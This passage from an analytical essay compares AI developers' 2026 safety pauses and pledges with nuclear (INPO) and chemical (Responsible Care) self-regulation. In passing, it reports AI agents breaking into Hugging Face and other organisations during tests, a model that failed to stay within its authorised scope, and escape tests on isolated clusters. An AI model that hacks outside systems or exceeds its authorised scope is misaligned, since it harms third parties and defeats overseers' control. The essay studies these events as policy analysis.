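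INPO at first sent its full reports to the whole industry, but it worded them cautiously because chief executives worried about the risks of putting criticism in writing. It then gave each report only to the plant's owner, which INPO's head said made discussions of problems more candid. The secrecy also kept the public from learning which plants were badly run.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. They insure their plants through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had tried. Olson would call these selective incentives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a similar mutual for AI developers, but the nuclear mutual covers the owners' losses on site, such as damaged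 equipment and lost power, not harm to the public.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) couldn't close a plant itself, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. Further inspections and stern letters achieved little. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, and other utilities took INPO more seriously afterwards.

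Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but he thought the government had contributed to that success. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), he argued that it helped that there were few companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### How much safer did the plants become?

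Unplanned outages became less frequent after Three Mile Island, and Taylor and Wolak report that the risk fell most at the plants that had been worst. We can't tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every utility belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare. The NRC also changed its oversight, and the industry became more concentrated.

Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, since a plant that breaks down sells no electricity. American reactors produced less than half their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. INPO was therefore partly promoting reliability, which companies will pay for anyway.

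The lack of another major accident is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 3,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them had one in 30 years.

INPO may also have displaced some public oversight. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) reports that the industry resisted intrusive government inspections of how companies managed their plants, and that the NRC deferred to INPO in the mid-1980s. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

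### Chemicals after Bhopal

The Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and environmental programme, in 1985. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989, almost five years after the Bhopal disaster. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls found that, apart from people living near a plant, the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

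Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste continually, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but, when King and Lenox wrote, had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

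King and Lenox tested whether this was enough, using government records of toxic releases from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally release in a given year. A facility that released more than this counted as dirty, and they averaged the facilities' scores for each company. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

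Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as expected, since they had the most reputation to lose. Companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were also more likely to join. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully. It is safest to conclude only that the study found no sign of a benefit to members, not that the programme made them worse.

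The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to companies that hadn't joined.

Their data cover routine pollution, because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. Responsible Care could have made another Bhopal less likely without reducing everyday releases. It is similarly hard to measure whether precautions make an AI catastrophe less likely.

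### A reputation that everyone shares

King and Lenox call the industry's good name a "reputational" commons. Overfishing directly harms the fishermen who share a fishery, but pollution harms a chemical company's reputation only if people notice and object. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving the public's opinion of them instead of their conduct.

Such a scheme can also hide differences between companies. After an accident, a careless member can cite its membership as evidence that it followed normal practice. Companies outside the scheme can free ride too. Nash notes that they enjoy many of the collective benefits of a trade association without joining. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care six years before King and Lenox published their results.

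The programme later became stricter. By 2002 it had replaced its codes with a new management system and required outside verification of a new security programme, according to the industry's response in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Basta called the programme's move towards mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

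Outside certification makes it harder for a company to adopt a code without following it. But an auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without showing that its plants pollute less. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so we can't use them to determine whether certification reduced pollution.

### How do AI developers compare?

| | Nuclear power under INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
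|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 utilities in 2010, all members | Up to 160 members among about 1,500 companies | About ten |
| Competition for customers | Limited at first by price regulation | Yes | Intense |
| Who checked conduct | INPO staff and other utilities | The companies themselves | Mostly the developers, with some outside evaluators |
| Penalties | Bad grades before peers, higher premiums, pressure on managers | Expulsion, never used | None in the White House Accord |
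| Regulator in reserve | NRC, able to close a plant | No outside body enforced the codes | Officials who have blocked releases without published criteria |

Comparing two industries isn't enough to tell which of these five differences mattered most, because the nuclear scheme had the advantage on all of them. Some evidence from oil helps isolate the role of government. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The National Commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture.

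AI developers have the advantage in numbers. In 1995, 45 companies operated American nuclear plants, so INPO managed with a considerably larger group.

AI developers face much stronger competitive pressure than regulated nuclear utilities. A utility whose prices the government sets gains little by running a reactor when it should be closed for repairs. Taylor and Wolak warn that a utility selling into an open market can gain much more. With running costs of $15 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $40,000 an hour above those costs at an ordinary price of $55. At $3,000, a price the Texas market reached in the summer of 2011, it earns about $3 million an hour. A developer deciding whether to delay a popular model faces a similar temptation.

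Competition also makes peer inspection harder. Engineers from one utility could inspect another's reactor without learning how to take its customers, but OpenAI would be unlikely to welcome inspectors from Google, who could learn things that help Google compete. When the National Commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling, oil executives worried about exposing proprietary information and facing antitrust claims. Independent evaluators could avoid exposing proprietary information to competitors if they had enough access. Brundage et al. (2026) write that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Evaluators also need staff who understand the technology as well as the developers do. INPO got such staff by matching industry salaries, which would be expensive in AI.

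The Frontier Model Forum, to which most leading American developers belong, could run a stricter scheme, but a trade body that also lobbies makes a poor inspector. Oil companies told the National Commission that the safety standards of their main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, reflected the "lowest common denominator". The commission wanted any new safety body to be separate from the institute.

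AI developers do face something like the threat of government intervention that can push an industry to regulate itself. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier releases on unspecified criteria, and that three states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

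This is real power, but it supports self-regulation less well than the NRC did. A utility knew that fixing the faults INPO found would keep it out of trouble with the NRC, whereas a developer can't know whether a good safety record will protect it when the criteria are secret. Some AI researchers would borrow more from nuclear regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below set limits.

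In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Finance also provides a cautionary example, a voluntary programme in which the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

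### Learning from an accident that people survive

Both industries acted only after an accident. Three Mile Island frightened the utilities into cooperating. Bhopal had many victims, but the chemical industry still had time to respond. An extreme AI catastrophe might leave nobody to found an institute or learn from the mistake.

Smaller accidents may come first, as the attack on Hugging Face did, but companies can learn too narrow a lesson from them. After the Exxon Valdez spill, oil companies and the government made tankers safer and prepared better for tanker spills. The National Commission found that they did too little to apply those lessons to offshore drilling, where the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010. AI developers could similarly contain agents better during cybersecurity tests but remain unprepared for a different kind of failure.

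## What have frontier developers done when safety was costly?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training runs and releases for the sake of safety. Such delays reduce the risk to everyone, but a developer may also have selfish reasons for them. It may need to repair its own systems after an accident, or want to strengthen its case for laws that would slow its competitors. These reasons can overlap, so it helps to ask what a company would have done if it counted only its own losses.

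### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes its original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The pledge applied regardless of what rivals did, but Anthropic could rewrite it and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

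Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Anthropic now recommends precautions for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do.

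| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

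A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. None of Anthropic's promises to delay applies when it is level with a careless rival, which is when competition gives it the least reason to be careful. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but rivals cannot rely on this because it does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

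The second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If Anthropic had four such competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

If care cost between 24 and 40 in the earlier two-developer example, a selfish developer would also be careful only if its rival was. Publishing a conditional promise can still help by making the rival more confident that others will match its care. An unconditional promise helps more if the rival would match it, but if care cost between 40 and 64, the rival would exploit it. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge makes sense if it fears that rivals would exploit an unconditional promise.

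Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the policy's most significant update yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he would rather Anthropic change the policy openly than silently break its promises later.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a rival is careless. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025)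 reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model, a second one may not help them much. But a model that might escape human control adds its own risk, even if a rival has already released one. If the rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI's has an independent 10% chance, releasing OpenAI's as well raises the total from 10% to 19%.

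According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so this clause may change.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some precautions to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers took them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

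A developer can't tell from any of these clauses exactly how careful it must be before its rivals respond. Similar uncertainty undermined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, which *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or use the internet (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). On 7 August it also paused internal work on its next model, Astra, that didn't meet stricter security controls. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier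 RL Training*). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power OpenAI's work requires. If that applied to all of the company's work, a fixed supply of chips would support about 83% as much work as before.

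A selfish company would probably have done much of this. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, faced questions from the Senate and could not safely continue the same kind of training. The repairs also helped other developers and the public, but the pause doesn't show that OpenAI gave much weight to their losses. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and began offering Astra to selected customers six days later.

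Critics can also cite a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI weakened one part of its safety work shortly before it had to strengthen others.

In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait, because a model that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product. But it gave up an October release, and the pause affected much more than one product. The argument that OpenAI accepted some loss for other people's benefit is therefore stronger here than in August.

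OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). That fits the theory of conditional restraint, but a company asking for common standards has an incentive to emphasise what it lost by acting alone.

By November, OpenAI was combining restraint with new releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's development and reports that they slow releases. OpenAI also cut whole computer clusters used for research training off from the internet and had its strongest models try to break out.

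Thirteen days before publishing that account, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which finds security flaws and works out how to attack them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped produce working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes. Those fixes can protect anyone who uses Linux, including competitors, but a stolen copy of the model could endanger the same people. Limiting access reduces that danger and lets OpenAI sell the model.

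### Anthropic's delays

In February, the month it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic began its longest delay of the year, holding back its Mythos model until June. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the critical blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If his account is right, Anthropic was willing to give up part of its lead for a delay it would no longer promise to make. However, he had an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice, and outsiders can't check how large the lead would have been.

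In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, so it had the same selfish reason as OpenAI to fix the problems.

On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also moved over 100 staff to safety, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

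According to Amodei, Anthropic planned to use the delay to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. Better protection against theft would benefit everyone, but it would also keep one of Anthropic's most valuable assets from competitors. His account therefore suggests that the delay would have contributed to the shared good, but that Anthropic's private benefit would have justified some of it.

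He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's main scenario, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a developer level with two rivals would lower its chance of winning from 33% to 31% by delaying six weeks. A delay also gives up more progress when models are improving faster. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace held, a six-week delay would forgo about as much of this improvement as a twelve-week delay would have a year before.

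Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company also kept selling new models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Neither point proves that the delay was false. Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. An evaluator with access to internal records could check the dates, but the public would have to rely on the evaluator's report.

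Anthropic's share price doesn't show how costly the delay was. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but investors already knew about a delay from the October filing. Tech Trenches points out that the stock was also joining MSCI's stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

### Calls for a slowdown and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and proposed three steps, which he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

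Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Altman also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are in an assurance game instead, and agreeing in public can help.

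Embedded evaluators could provide some of that assurance by making secret racing harder. They also expose a developer's own failures, which is a drawback for any developer that invites them. But they may find that a rival is speeding up, as METR did at Anthropic, and that could encourage the others to race. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has announced a programme with outside evaluators, though thezvi judged it fell short of Altman's pledge. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports doubts about how independent such groups are, because some have close ties to the companies and rely on the same funders.

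Amodei argues that careful developers can influence rivals even without an agreement, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. This would make safety partly a private good, because it helps a company hire.

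OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its policy in 2023, and Altman matched the pledge on evaluators almost immediately. Both moves fit Amodei's account, but OpenAI was also responding to public pressure. Staff can also object to Anthropic's conduct. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down* describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

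Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the call for a slowdown. He implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need one, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If developers can be trusted to delay dangerous models by themselves, a common rule would add a burden for little benefit. But even if Meta is sincere, it could release a model sooner than would be best for the public, because most of the harm would fall on others. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that he doesn't believe companies can scale AI safely, and that they should stop putting their vast computing power into improving models.

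Two weeks later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Because it has no penalties and no limit on speed, Meta could sign without accepting the slowdown that Zuckerberg had rejected.

The accord may still be useful if audits reveal careless practices to people who can do something about them. A developer that already had such controls had to change little to sign, and signing may have reduced the pressure for binding law. OpenAI has linked its embedded evaluators to the accord, which is some evidence of follow-through. But it had promised to invite evaluators before it signed, so the accord doesn't fully explain their presence.

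### Rules for everyone

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed stricter common rules. Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to slow AI models' contribution to building their successors. He also wants to block training or deployment if a model reaches certain capabilities before safety has improved enough. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

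If a developer trained a new frontier model every 120 days, Anthropic's own rule would keep each model out of capability research for about 12% of that time, and the proposed law would keep it out for 50% to 75%. A developer that fears losing ground should be willing to wait longer if its rivals must wait too. The theory therefore fits Anthropic doing less alone than it asks of everyone. So does Amodei's simpler explanation, reported by Tech Trenches, that the 14-day rule is an experiment.

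OpenAI's proposal concerns how capable models may become before people can monitor them reliably. Its first threshold would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued that developers should agree on how to measure progress and how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. Shared measures would reduce uncertainty about when developers should hold back, but they would need evidence besides perplexity to judge whether a model was dangerous.

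Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the kind of rules Amodei wants would let established developers write the law and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it. The first concern is serious because some compliance costs are fixed. If legally required safety work cost $500 million a year, it would take less than 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $70 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $1 billion.

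It is less clear whether Anthropic would gain overall. Its models write more than 80% of the code added to its own systems, so a waiting period could hurt it more than it would hurt a rival that relies less on AI for research. A rule that applied only to frontier models would also spare small companies until they came close to the frontier. A developer's support for regulation doesn't reveal its motive, because one that sincerely wants to slow down could ask for the same law as one that wants to keep out competitors. Accepting rules that hurt it more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

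Developers could also agree on limits among themselves, but a deal to delay products might raise prices and protect established companies from competition, so competition law could hinder it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an exemption from that law "a ruse". An exemption limited to sharing safety tests would pose less risk to competition than one that let companies agree on release dates.

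Google's conduct illustrates why Anthropic and OpenAI might want rules that bind rivals. After its leadership agreed in September that AI should advance more slowly, Google released four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The releases give little sign that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses led Google to slow down. However, both companies also released models in those months, and releasing models quickly doesn't prove that Google tested them carelessly.

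### Cheap cooperation and uneven standards

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has made more progress on work that requires little sacrifice from its members. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This information is partly a club good, because every member can use it and the forum can withhold it from outsiders. Sharing it needn't slow any member's development. The forum also has an AI Safety Fund, but the fund is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

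Standards also differ between developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, grades them in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers grades in the D range. The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, so the index may underrate secretive developers. The grades also predate the pauses of 2026. But if precautions differ roughly as much as the grades do, further restraint by the most careful developers would leave much of the industry's risk in place.
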